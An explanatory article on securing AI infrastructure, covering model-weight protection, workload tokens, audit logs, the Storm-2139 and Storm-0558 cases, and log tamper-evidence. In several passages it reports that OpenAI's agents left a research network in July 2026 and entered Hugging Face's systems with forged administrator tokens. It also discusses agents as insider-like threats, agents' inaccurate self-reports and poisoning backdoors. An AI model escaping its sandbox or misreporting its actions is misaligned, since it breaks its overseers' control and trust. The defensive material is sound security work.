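# Infrastructure Security for AI Systems: Identity, Logging, Network Segmentation and Extended Detection

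## What is being protected, and what does each of the four controls do?

Infrastructure security for AI systems protects the computers, networks, storage and user accounts that organisations use to build and run AI models. The most valuable thing on that infrastructure is usually a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without its developer's consent. Much of the protection comes from four kinds of control taken from general computer security: identity management, event logging, network segmentation, and extended detection and response.

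In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explained why a thief would want the weights file. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a US cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, but the weights might reveal it. The stakes have since risen, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the research investment behind model weights in the billions of dollars.

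### The parts of a developer's infrastructure

Training happens on a cluster, a group of machines that scheduling software runs as one system. Accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs, do most of the arithmetic. The research network described in OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Kubernetes, a widely used scheduling program, assigned work to its machines. A training run periodically saves the model's weights to a storage service in files called checkpoints. OpenAI connected that storage to the research network through private links, which kept the storage off the open internet.

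Finished weights then go to inference servers, which load a model and answer users' requests. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights during inference, says that training clusters tend to be uniform and purpose-built, with tightly controlled configurations. Inference is spread over rented accelerators, shared data centres and many locations, and the same checkpoint stays in place through millions of requests. A popular model's weights therefore exist in many copies, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way attackers get round a good defence.

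Research sandboxes are environments built to confine the code inside them. Developers use them to train and test models that write and run programs. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI added gVisor, software that puts another layer between a program and the machine it runs on.

Many workloads (programs or jobs, as opposed to people) also depend on shared services, including stores for passwords and keys, pipelines that build and release code, and package mirrors. A package mirror is an internal copy of public software libraries that lets machines without Internet access install what they need. The mirror must fetch its packages from somewhere, and a service that connects to both the sandbox and the outside world creates a path between them. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents left a research network and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's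 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the next month, lists removing potentially vulnerable shared services as one of the repairs.

The remaining two parts are the control plane and the staff's laptops and accounts. The control plane is the set of interfaces through which administrators and automated tools create machines, change networks and grant permissions. Anyone who controls it can change the protections on everything else. Staff laptops and accounts matter because people log in through them, and an intruder who takes over a researcher's account starts with whatever access the researcher had.

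### What attackers want, and who they are

Copying the weights has drawn the most attention of any attacker's aim, but it is hard to say how often it has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. Both may be right, because someone with authorized access can leak weights without anyone stealing them. RAND also noted that most intrusions by the most capable groups last for years before anyone discovers them, so the lack of publicly confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have occurred.

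An attacker may prefer to alter a model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. A subverted coding model might write exploitable bugs only for certain customers. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route, and cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Someone who posts those documents on the public web never enters the developer's network, so the four controls have no login to refuse or connection to block. The controls apply to tampering inside the network, such as changing a dataset after its collection or replacing a checkpoint in storage.

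Data, code and research methods are also targets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An important method may fit in a chat message, which an alarm for large transfers would miss.

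Finally, the computing power itself needs protection. An intruder can mine cryptocurrency or run their own model on a developer's accelerators without stealing any files. Other attackers may only want to stop the service, though Banerjee and Aarne think commercial pressure already makes developers take outages seriously.

Outside attackers range from opportunists to state intelligence services. RAND interviewed 32 experts, whose estimates were similar for weaker attackers but varied widely for the strongest. They broadly agreed that insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it, are a significant risk. Attacks can also come through a supplier, via a compromised software library or a cloud provider's own staff. Even a supplier's unintentional mistake can affect many customers. The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) cites a July 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's container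 software that affected customers regardless of which cloud they used.

The newest threat on the list is an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, acting beyond its assigned task. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) places autonomous misbehaviour beside insiders and weight theft as a threat from models used inside a developer. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts and listed threat modelling for AI systems that attack their own host infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. To a defender, an agent resembles an insider because the developer has already given it a machine and some credentials. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist for AI systems in operation, draws the same parallel, giving insider threats as the reason to restrict a language model's access to internal services.

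### The four controls

**Identity management** determines who is making a request and what they may do. A person or workload presents a credential, such as a password, key or token. The system checks that the credential is valid and that the identity has permission to make the request. Under the principle of least privilege, each identity has only the permissions its task needs. An inherent weakness is that the system checks the credential but not who holds it, so a bearer token works for anyone who has it.

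**Event logging** keeps an audit log of who did what to which resource, when, and with what result, but does not itself block any action. For example, an entry might show that a training job's account read a certain checkpoint at 02:14 and that the storage service allowed it. Large organisations collect these records in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, a central store where analysts search the logs and automatic rules run against them.

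**Network segmentation** controls which systems can connect to each other. Engineers divide the network into zones and allow only listed connections between them. For example, an inference server may be able to fetch a model but not connect to the training data. Engineers can also restrict egress, the traffic that leaves a zone or the whole organisation, in the same way. Segmentation works even against someone with a valid password, as long as that password doesn't also give access to the network's settings.

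**Detection and response** means looking for patterns of activity that could be an attack and acting on them. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) puts a sensor on each machine. The sensor reports which programs start, which files they open and where they connect, and it can kill a program or cut the machine off. Extended detection and response (XDR) combines those reports with telemetry, the stream of events from identity systems, networks and cloud services. *Chapter 7 — Infrastructure*, an undated and anonymous chapter of an online book on AI security, treats a single failed login as uninteresting, but a burst of failures followed by a success from a new address and then bulk access to data as suspicious. Combining the reports matters here because no single machine's records contain the whole sequence. XDR overlaps with SIEM, and vendors blur the distinction. Roughly, a SIEM is built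 to store and search records from any source, while XDR is built around a fixed set of sensors and the ability to act on what they report.

### An intrusion in four steps

Suppose an intruder tricks a researcher into giving up a login token. The intruder uses it to enter the research network and finds, on a shared machine, a key to a more powerful account. Security staff use the term "lateral movement" for going from one machine or account to another like this. That account can read the stored model weights, so the intruder copies a checkpoint to a machine inside the network and then sends it to a server outside.

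| Step | Identity management | Audit log | Segmentation | EDR and XDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a credential | Can prevent, with a second proof of identity | Records the login, under the victim's name | Does not prevent the theft; limits where the credential is useful | Can detect malicious software on the laptop or a login from an odd place |
| Move | Can prevent, if permissions are narrow | Records logins and new permissions | Can prevent, by refusing unlisted connections | Can detect, and can isolate the machine |
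| Take | Can prevent, unless the account may read weights | Records the read, if the storage service logs reads | Can prevent reads from the wrong zone | Can detect a bulk read unlike the account's past behaviour |
| Leave | Little effect | Records the connection, if network logging is on | Can prevent, by refusing unlisted destinations | Can connect the read with the outgoing traffic |

In the bottom row, once the file is on a machine that the intruder controls, permissions on the original storage no longer help, and prevention depends mostly on limits on egress. This is also where detection has its best chance. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) works through a theft of this kind from a model registry, the catalogue in which a developer keeps versions of its models. One signal is a download far larger than a routine query would produce, and another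 is a spike in outgoing traffic of about the same size soon afterwards. Either could be innocent, but a match between them should prompt an urgent response at any hour.

Not every attack takes all four steps. Insiders and agents already have the credential, and someone stealing computing power doesn't need to take anything out of the system. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, also includes break-ins, bribery, eavesdropping on hardware and imitating a model through its public interface. The table does not cover most of these.

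### How much of this is special to AI?

*Chapter 7 — Infrastructure* says that AI infrastructure differs very little from ordinary infrastructure. A GPU machine is a virtual machine or container host with an extra chip, an inference server does the work of a web server, and a model registry resembles any other software registry. The chapter opens with a healthcare company whose inference machines ran a contaminated software image that mined cryptocurrency and exposed patients' queries. Default permissions, an undivided network and an alert that staff had dismissed as noise all contributed. The chapter names neither the company nor a source, so the story is only an illustration. OpenAI's 2024 description of its infrastructure is better support for the general claim, since it consists largely of standard cloud parts such as Microsoft's identity service, role-based permissions in Kubernetes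 and a list of approved outside destinations.

Sara Ann Brackett similarly argues in the Atlantic Council brief that securing AI infrastructure means securing the cloud it runs on. Like the chapter, she adds that because accelerators are scarce, organisations in a hurry to get them may postpone security work.

The usual methods do not fit a few assets, including model weights. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), weights have to be online to be useful. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can keep its keys offline, and the organisations that issue the Internet's root certificates can split a key among several people and lock the pieces away. But a model that serves millions of users must sit decrypted on working machines. OpenAI therefore wanted accelerators that prove their identity cryptographically, so that only those accelerators could decrypt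 the weights, though it conceded that the technology was young. RAND observed that weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice, and that most uses do not require anyone to read the whole file.

AI researchers' need for broad access differs only in degree from that of staff at other organizations. Their experiments change quickly, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it sometimes had to allow exceptions to its rules, with other safeguards to compensate. Banks and hospitals also make exceptions, though seldom where a single file is worth so much.

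Code that models write and run is the stronger case for something new. The table of controls from *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, calls for access control, segmentation and logging in every phase from design to operation. It calls for runtime monitoring and anomaly detection only from deployment onwards. That timing suits ordinary software, which does nothing on its own during development, but models can write and run code before they are deployed. The July 2026 intrusion started in a research network. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation wherever model-written code runs. It also monitors reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, well before those models are released.

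Gekker and colleagues recommend keeping proven methods and developing new ones only for risks specific to AI. Several of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but this advice hardly promotes those companies' products, and it fits the evidence above. A developer with an undivided network and shared passwords would not yet benefit from an accelerator that decrypts model weights itself.

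## How does a system decide who may reach a model's weights?

A system decides who may reach a model's weights in two steps. Authentication establishes who is requesting the file, and authorisation determines whether that identity may have it. A researcher who logs in correctly but gets a permission error when opening a checkpoint has passed authentication and failed authorisation. Stronger logins do little to protect the weights if half the company has permission to read them. Limiting that permission to a few people doesn't help much either if an intruder can easily log in as one of them.

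People and workloads need different access controls. A person can touch a security key or ask a colleague for approval, but an inference server that restarts at night has to fetch its model with nobody present.

### Access for people

Large organisations usually use single sign-on for their staff. An employee logs in once to a central identity provider, which gives each internal service a signed statement of who the employee is. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues), a US government standard, calls these statements assertions. The services never handle the employee's password, and when someone leaves, administrators can close one account instead of dozens. But an intruder who takes over the identity provider can enter every service that relies on it.

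Multi-factor authentication adds a second proof to the password, such as a code from a phone app. Attackers can steal the code with a fake login page and enter it on the real page seconds after the employee types it. Phishing-resistant methods replace the code with a private key stored on a hardware device, phone or laptop, so the employee has no code to give away. The login service sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the address of the page open in the browser. A signature made on the fake page would contain the wrong address, so the real service would reject it.

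This protects only the login. After the employee logs in, the service gives the browser a session token so that they don't have to log in again for every page, and malicious software on the laptop can copy that token.

Authorisation starts from a list of which identities may read which files. In the simplest version, an administrator grants a permission, which lasts until someone removes it. The AI developer Anthropic recommends a design in which nobody has persistent access to the most critical systems. Instead, staff ask a coworker for access, give a business reason, and get it for a limited time. Anthropic says major technology companies already use this pattern widely and that AI laboratories with fewer resources can use it too.

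Suppose a researcher needs to read a checkpoint for two hours a week. If the permission is permanent, an intruder who takes over the account can read the checkpoint during any of the week's 168 hours. If it lasts only for those two hours, the intruder has to use the account then or ask a coworker for a new grant, which may make the coworker suspicious. Microsoft uses a similar arrangement to protect its customers' data. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen credentials, employees who review flagged prompts need a manager's approval at the time of the review and must work from specially secured computers.

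Dual authorisation requires two people to approve an operation. Anthropic requires it for access to model weights as part of its ASL-3 protections, which include more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter form of two-person approval. Security Level 5 is the highest level in a scheme that RAND published in 2024, and is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft adapts control AC-3(2) from the catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's version requires two authorised people to approve whichever commands an organisation selects, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. The SL5 draft emphasises operations involving the weights or the cryptographic keys that protect them.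 For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian, someone in the highest of five tiers of staff vetting. Custodians and their references are interviewed, and the organisation closely monitors custodians' work on its systems and restricts what they may do after they leave.

The draft requires software to enforce the rule. It can do this through an approval workflow or split knowledge, in which each person holds only part of a key. With split knowledge, an administrator who bypasses the workflow still cannot decrypt the weights alone.

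A second approval does little good if the approver cannot tell what they are approving. The draft also requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs with direct access to the weights, so approvers can agree to a fixed piece of code rather than to any commands a colleague might enter later.

### Access for workloads

Because two people cannot approve every load of a model onto an inference server, a developer approves a rule once, such as "the production inference job may read this model", and software applies it from then on. Anyone who can change the rule or the job's code can therefore reach the weights without asking anyone, so those changes also need a second approver.

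Each job then has to prove that it is the one in the rule. The older method is to put a long-lived key in the job's configuration, where anyone who can read the configuration can copy it. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, replaces the stored key with a token that the job requests when it needs one. Reading a checkpoint with such a token takes four steps:

1. The job asks an identity service on its own machine for a token. It does not present a password. The identity service examines the process making the request, including, for example, the Kubernetes account it runs under, and compares the result with a register of known workloads.
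2. If there is a match, the issuer creates a short-lived token, signs it with a private signing key, and gives it to the job.
3. The job sends the token to the storage service along with its request.
4. The storage service checks the token's signature, expiry, audience and scope, and either returns the file or refuses.

The table shows what the token might contain. The values are invented, but most of the fields come from SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID*, the specification for this type of token, and from a sample in OpenAI's developer documentation.

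| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `alg` | `ES256` | The signature method |
| `kid` | `signing-key-7` | Which of the issuer's keys signed the token |
| `iss` | `research-cluster-issuer` | The issuer |
| `sub` | `spiffe://lab/research/evaluate-checkpoints` | The workload's identity |
| `aud` | `weights-storage` | The audience, meaning the service that should accept the token |
| `iat` | `1790000000` | Time of issue, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
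| `exp` | `1790000900` | Expiry, 900 seconds (15 minutes) later |
| `scope` | `checkpoints:read` | What the token permits |

SPIFFE does not define a scope field. It allows extra fields, but the issuer and the storage service have to agree on what those fields mean. Other systems leave scope out of the token and have the storage service look up the workload's permissions.

The issuer signs the token's fields but does not encrypt them, so anyone who has the token can read them, but nobody can change them without invalidating the signature. The storage service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, which cannot be used to sign new tokens. SPIFFE permits only a fixed list of signature methods, because the flexibility of earlier designs led to a series of vulnerabilities. The storage service must also reject a token if it has expired, with a small allowance for differences between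 clocks, or if its audience field does not include the storage service.

The audience check prevents a service that receives a job's token from using it to impersonate the job to another service. If a job sends a reporting service a token that is also addressed to the weights store, an intruder in the reporting service can forward it to the weights store and read checkpoints as the job. SPIFFE therefore strongly recommends one audience per token and discourages broad values such as "production". Scope also limits the damage, since an intruder with a read-only token cannot replace a checkpoint with an altered one.

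Workloads often need services that another company runs. The large cloud providers handle this with a token exchange, often called workload identity federation, and OpenAI offers one to customers whose programs call its models. The customer's program presents its SPIFFE token. OpenAI checks the token against the issuer and audience that the customer registered, matches the workload's identity to an account, and returns its own short-lived access token. The customer no longer has to store a permanent key.

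Administrators can still set up the exchange too loosely. A wildcard in the matching rule lets every workload whose name shares the prefix obtain a token. If the administrator selects no permissions, the token carries all of the account's permissions. OpenAI advises exact matching for privileged workloads.

Developers can also give identities of this kind to AI agents and, with keys built into the hardware, to individual chips.

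### How token checks fail

The token in the table is a bearer token, so a thief who copies it can pass all four checks until the token expires. Binding the token to a private key that the job holds prevents this. Under RFC 8705, an Internet standard, the token contains a fingerprint of the job's certificate, which the storage service compares with the certificate used to set up the connection. Under RFC 9449, the token contains a fingerprint of a public key, and the job uses the matching private key to sign a short proof for each request. The proof covers the request's type and address. Someone who has copied only the token cannot pass either test.

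SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* specifies a newer token that works similarly. The token contains the workload's public key, and services must refuse it unless the sender proves that it has the private key. The specification advises tying each proof to a specific action, because a thief could reuse an intercepted proof for many purposes if it named only the recipient. Its sample token lasts an hour, while the recommended life of a bearer token is between a few seconds and a few minutes. The longer life is reasonable because the token is useless without the private key. Binding the token to a key gives little protection against an intruder who controls the workload's machine, because the intruder can copy the private key along with the token or, if the key is in protected hardware, have the hardware sign proofs.

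Shared credentials also prevent investigators from telling which job read the weights. If twelve jobs read checkpoints with the same key, the storage log shows that key for every read. Revoking the key stops all twelve jobs, which gives staff a reason to delay revoking it. In the July 2026 intrusion, a single shared secret gave access to several of Hugging Face's clusters.

Giving each person and workload a separate identity solves most of the problem of tracing reads of a model's weights. The newer SPIFFE token can also include a unique identifier, which lets investigators match a read in the storage log with the issuer's record of creating the token. The match may not show which running copy of a job read the weights, because an issuer can give the same token to several copies on one machine.

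Stealing a signing key is much more serious than stealing a token. Whoever has the key can create a token for any identity that the issuer serves, with any scope and expiry date, and the storage service will accept it as valid. Multi-factor authentication and dual authorisation do not help, because the thief never logs in or requests approval. Binding does not help either, since the thief can bind the forged token to their own key. OpenAI's agents used forged administrator tokens in the July 2026 intrusion.

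In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST says that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with. He advises organisations to keep signing keys out of unsecured storage and to destroy them fully once they are no longer in use. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft he co-wrote (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), warns that weaknesses in protecting, validating and revoking tokens still put US federal systems and cloud services at serious risk, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*.

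A common safeguard is a hardware security module, a device that signs data on request but does not release the signing key. An intruder who can send requests to the module can still obtain signed tokens, but only until defenders cut off the connection. Defenders can also compare the storage service's records with the issuer's. A token that the service accepted but the issuer has no record of creating is probably a forgery.

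### A 90-day key and a 15-minute token

A thief who copies a 90-day key at the moment it is issued can use it for 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token stolen at the same point. If the theft happens at a random point in the credential's life, the thief has an average of 45 days with the key and seven and a half minutes with the token.

The comparison changes if the thief controls the machine where the job runs. The table assumes that the thief starts on the day of issue and that defenders respond immediately if they notice.

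| What the thief has | Access if nobody notices | Access if defenders notice after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a 90-day key | 90 days | 10 days |
| A copy of a 15-minute token | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Control of the machine that renews the token | As long as the control lasts | 10 days, plus up to 15 minutes |

In the bottom row, the identity service recognises the job and issues a new token every 15 minutes, as designed. Ninety days of access takes 8,640 tokens, which a simple program can collect. The short lifetime stops the intruder from using an old copy elsewhere, but it does not shorten the intrusion. To end it, defenders have to remove the intruder from the machine or stop the issuer from serving that job. Even then, the last token may keep working until it expires, because the storage service can check it without contacting the issuer. SPIFFE has no mechanism for telling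 services that a token of the newer kind has been revoked.

A token that lasts 15 minutes may also give an attacker enough time to steal a model, since a one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Limiting transfer speed would help even more than shortening the token's life further.

### The Storm-2139 case

In its case against a group that it calls Storm-2139, Microsoft alleges that the group used stolen long-lived keys to generate prohibited content with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, which discovered the misuse in late July 2024, each key was a string of 52 random letters and numbers, and the keys belonged to multiple customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The group allegedly built software that sent requests to the service with the stolen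 keys, and used it to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025), published the following February, named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It reported that members of the group had taken exposed credentials from public sources and resold access to others, but in its complaint Microsoft had said it did not know exactly how the group obtained all the keys. The size of the operation is also uncertain. A tipster's email that Microsoft published mentions a proxy with more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft did not confirm the number. The complaint states only that the services taken were worth more than $5,000, the threshold for a claim under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

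Valid keys were enough to use the models, so the group did not need the weights. Microsoft noticed the prohibited content. Three of the accused users had apparently not generated any, so a content filter would have had nothing to flag in their use.

Short-lived tokens would have made old credentials on public websites useless. Microsoft already advised customers to use its identity service, Entra ID, for production workloads, or to monitor who had their keys and replace the keys regularly. But most Azure services used keys for authentication by default. Customers who accepted the default had weaker protection, so that choice of default is partly to blame for the thefts.

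### Does tight access slow research?

Researchers object that controls like these slow their work, and for some this is clearly true. Someone studying a model's internals may want to examine the weights many times a day and change their code after each look. If 50 researchers each make four requests a day and a second person spends five minutes reviewing each request, the approvals take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day, not counting the time researchers spend waiting. Approvers with that workload may also start approving requests without reading them.

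One answer is to approve a period of access rather than each command, as in the design Anthropic recommends. If each of the 50 researchers needs only one approval a day, the total falls to about four hours. The drawback is that an intruder who takes over an account during an approved period can do anything the approval allows.

A system can also require approval in fewer places. Thiergart and colleagues keep the weights in isolated enclaves and let researchers experiment in the wider network around them. Code in that network, including experiments that AI models write and run themselves, can run without a full human review if it stays in a confined environment with few privileges. Many researchers never need to enter an enclave, and the number could be large, since RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require reading the whole weight file.

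But training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings all need direct access to the weights. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher who changes one line must have the code tested and signed again. For these researchers the objection still holds. The draft does not expect laboratories to accept this restriction yet. It aims to let them switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so they must build the facilities and order the hardware years earlier.

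## What should be logged, and when can a log be trusted?

Someone using a stolen account or token passes the same access checks as its owner, so a developer also needs to log every successful read of a weight file. A single log rarely shows who was behind a read, because the storage service records the workload that requested the file, and the person who started that workload appears only in other systems' logs.

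### One read in eight kinds of log

Suppose a researcher with the account `mlee` asks an AI agent to evaluate a checkpoint. The agent submits a job that reads the checkpoint with the 15-minute token from the earlier example, issued at 14:13:20 UTC on 21 September 2026. The entries below are invented. The identity system appears twice, for the researcher's login and for the job's token.

| Layer | Time (UTC) | Sample entry | Link to other entries |
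|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider (login) | 14:02:11 | `mlee` signed in from laptop 10.8.4.20, session `s-41` | Session |
| Agent's tool call | 14:12:50 | `eval-agent`, in session `s-41`, called `submit_job`, request `r-7c1` | Session, request |
| Control plane | 14:12:52 | `eval-agent` added machine `gpu-214`, address 10.20.3.14, request `r-7c1` | Request, machine |
| Cluster scheduler | 14:13:05 | Started job `j-903` on `gpu-214` as `evaluate-checkpoints`, request `r-7c1` | Request, job |
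| Host process | 14:13:12 | `python evaluate.py`, process 5521, job `j-903`, on `gpu-214` | Job, process |
| Identity provider (token) | 14:13:20 | Issued token `t-58` to `evaluate-checkpoints`, process 5521 on `gpu-214` | Process, token |
| Storage read | 14:13:22 | Allowed read of `checkpoint-1200`, 1 TB, token `t-58`, from 10.20.3.14 | Token, address |
| Network flow | 14:13:22 to 14:26:42 | 1 TB from weights storage to 10.20.3.14 | Address, time |
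| Inference request | 14:31:40 | 812-token prompt to `checkpoint-1200`, job `j-903` | Job |

To find the person responsible, an investigator works back from the storage entry. Its token, `t-58`, also appears in the issuer's entry, along with process 5521. The host's entry links that process to job `j-903`, and the scheduler's entry links the job to request `r-7c1`. The agent's tool call includes that request identifier and session `s-41`, which belongs to `mlee`. If the scheduler did not save the request identifier, the investigator could trace the token only as far as the job and would have to guess from the times who started it.

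The network entry doesn't include a user or job, so an investigator can match it to the other entries only by address and time. Clusters reuse addresses, so 10.20.3.14 may belong to someone else's job an hour later. If the storage service's clock ran just five seconds slow, it would record the read at 14:13:17, three seconds before the issuer created the token, and the investigator might mistake a legitimate token for a forgery.

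*Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), a White House memorandum known as M-21-31, required US agencies to record in each log entry the time to the millisecond, source and destination addresses, a device identifier, a session or transaction identifier and, where appropriate, the user and the command. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (ASD’s ACSC, 2024), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from seven other countries, repeats most of that list and recommends that every system use UTC.

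Whether an entry can be trusted also depends on which program writes it. An agent's own account of its actions may be wrong or incomplete, so the software that carries out the agent's commands should write the tool-call entry, and the agent should not be able to edit it. Similarly, an intruder who controls `gpu-214` can falsify the host's process entries but not the storage service's record of the read, because a different system writes that record.

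### The log that exposed Storm-0558

Many organisations do not log when data is read. Amazon's audit service, CloudTrail, leaves out reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns on this logging and pays for it. A 2023 hacking campaign showed how much read logs can matter, although the intruders were after email rather than stored files.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. It used the key to forge tokens and read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report on the intrusion. The State Department noticed in June 2023, about a month after the access began, because its staff had set up an alert on MailItemsAccessed, a log entry that Microsoft's mail service writes when someone opens a message. The alert showed an unfamiliar application reading mail.

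There were no logins to notice, so the record of reads was the customer's best chance of catching the intruders. At the time, Microsoft included that record only in its more expensive subscriptions, so many victims could not have found the intrusion the same way. After criticism, Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give more customers these logs at no extra charge and keep standard audit logs for 180 days, up from 90.

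After investigating how the group had obtained the signing key, Microsoft reported in September 2023 that it too lacked logs that could show the theft, because of its retention policies. The board concluded that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group got the key.

### Protecting a log from the intruder it describes

Intruders sometimes edit or delete the logs on a machine they have taken over. The basic defence is to send each entry off the machine quickly. An intruder with full control has up to five minutes to delete the evidence of their arrival if the machine forwards its log every five minutes, but almost no time if it forwards each entry within a second.

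Logs should be sent to a separate account with its own administrators, on a separate part of the network. The sending machine needs permission to add entries but not to read, change or delete them. ASD's ACSC also advises organisations to treat unexpected clearing of logs as suspicious.

Write-once storage protects the log from the people who run the system that stores it. The storage service prevents anyone from changing or deleting an entry until a set date. An intruder who can change the logging settings may still stop new entries from arriving, and one who can destroy the encryption key may make the old ones unreadable.

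**Hash chaining** makes changes to a log detectable. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same value. For each entry e_i, the logging software combines the entry with the previous hash:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

The symbol `||` means joining the two pieces end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Changing entry 500 therefore changes h_500 and every hash after it. But an intruder who can edit a log of 1,000 entries can also recalculate the last 501 hashes, which takes a laptop well under a second. The chain is useful only if someone keeps a copy of h_1000 where the intruder cannot change it. If the final hash recalculated from the log matches that copy, nobody has altered, removed, inserted or reordered any of the first 1,000 entries since the copy was made.

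CloudTrail can similarly produce a signed file every hour that contains the hashes of the latest log files and the signature of the previous hour's file. Customers can use these files to check past logs, but entries newer than the last signed file are not yet protected this way.

In a 1999 paper on audit logs for forensics, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a way to stop an intruder who takes over a logging machine from forging earlier entries. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, calculates the next key from that key with a one-way function, and then erases the old key. The intruder gets the current key but cannot work backwards to the earlier ones.

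None of these methods can prove that a log is complete or was true when the software wrote it. If an intruder turns off process logging on `gpu-214` before copying the weights, the chain has no entry for the copying and still passes every check. If the intruder makes the logging software write a false entry, the chain preserves it.

Ordinary faults cause the same problem. Between 2 and 19 September 2024, a bug stopped some of Microsoft's internal monitoring programs from uploading log data. Customers received incomplete logs from several services, including the identity service Entra and Microsoft's own SIEM, Sentinel. Microsoft said an attack had not caused the loss, but a customer investigating an intrusion in those weeks may have had no record of some logins. If the customer had calculated a hash chain over the entries that did arrive, it would not have revealed the missing ones.

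Detecting missing entries takes other methods. The source can number its entries, so a jump from 4,017 to 4,020 shows that two are missing. It can also send a test entry every minute, and the SIEM can raise an alarm if one fails to arrive. Young required agencies to send an alert in near real time whenever logging stopped unexpectedly. A partial loss like Microsoft's is harder to notice because entries keep coming, so the customer also has to compare the number of entries with the usual volume.

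### How much would a cluster record?

A log of everything that happens on a large cluster would be enormous. The table shows the estimated daily volume for a cluster of 1,000 machines with eight accelerators each. The rates and sizes are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, and real values could be several times higher or lower.

| Source | Assumed rate | Size per entry | Data per day |
|---|---|---|---|
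| Host processes and file access | 50 per second per machine | 500 bytes | 2.16 TB |
| Network flows | 20 per second per machine | 200 bytes | 0.35 TB |
| Storage reads | 10 per second per machine | 600 bytes | 0.52 TB |
| Inference requests, with their text | 2,000 per second in total | 8,000 bytes | 1.38 TB |
| Identity, control plane and scheduler | 10 million per day | 1,000 bytes | 0.01 TB |
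| Agents' tool calls | 5 million per day | 4,000 bytes | 0.02 TB |
| **Total** | **About 7 billion entries per day** | | **4.4 TB** |

If a SIEM costs $2 per gigabyte to take in and search, this cluster's logs cost about $8,900 a day, or $3.2 million a year. Keeping a full year of logs in an archive at one cent per gigabyte per month costs about $190,000 a year. The difference explains why organisations sample logs or leave some out of the SIEM. ASD's ACSC recommends collecting logs in secure central storage and forwarding only selected ones to a SIEM or XDR system.

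CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, an August 2026 guide for US agencies, also warns against keeping the only permanent copy of a log in the SIEM. The SIEM's processing can remove detail from an entry as it arrives, so analysts may have only a summary when they need the original (Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*).

Random sampling saves money but often misses rare events. If a storage service logs a random 1% of reads, it has a 99% chance of missing the theft of a model checkpoint that can be copied in a single read. If the checkpoint is split into 100 files, each read separately, the chance of logging at least one read rises to 63% (1 − 0.99^100), but the log still won't show how much the thief took.

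Choosing by type of event works much better. Most storage reads in the table are training jobs fetching data. If jobs read weight files 10,000 times a day, a complete record of those reads takes 6 megabytes. Adding all the identity, control-plane, scheduler and tool-call entries brings the total to about 30 gigabytes, which costs about $22,000 a year in the SIEM. The developer could leave everything else in the archive and search it only after an incident.

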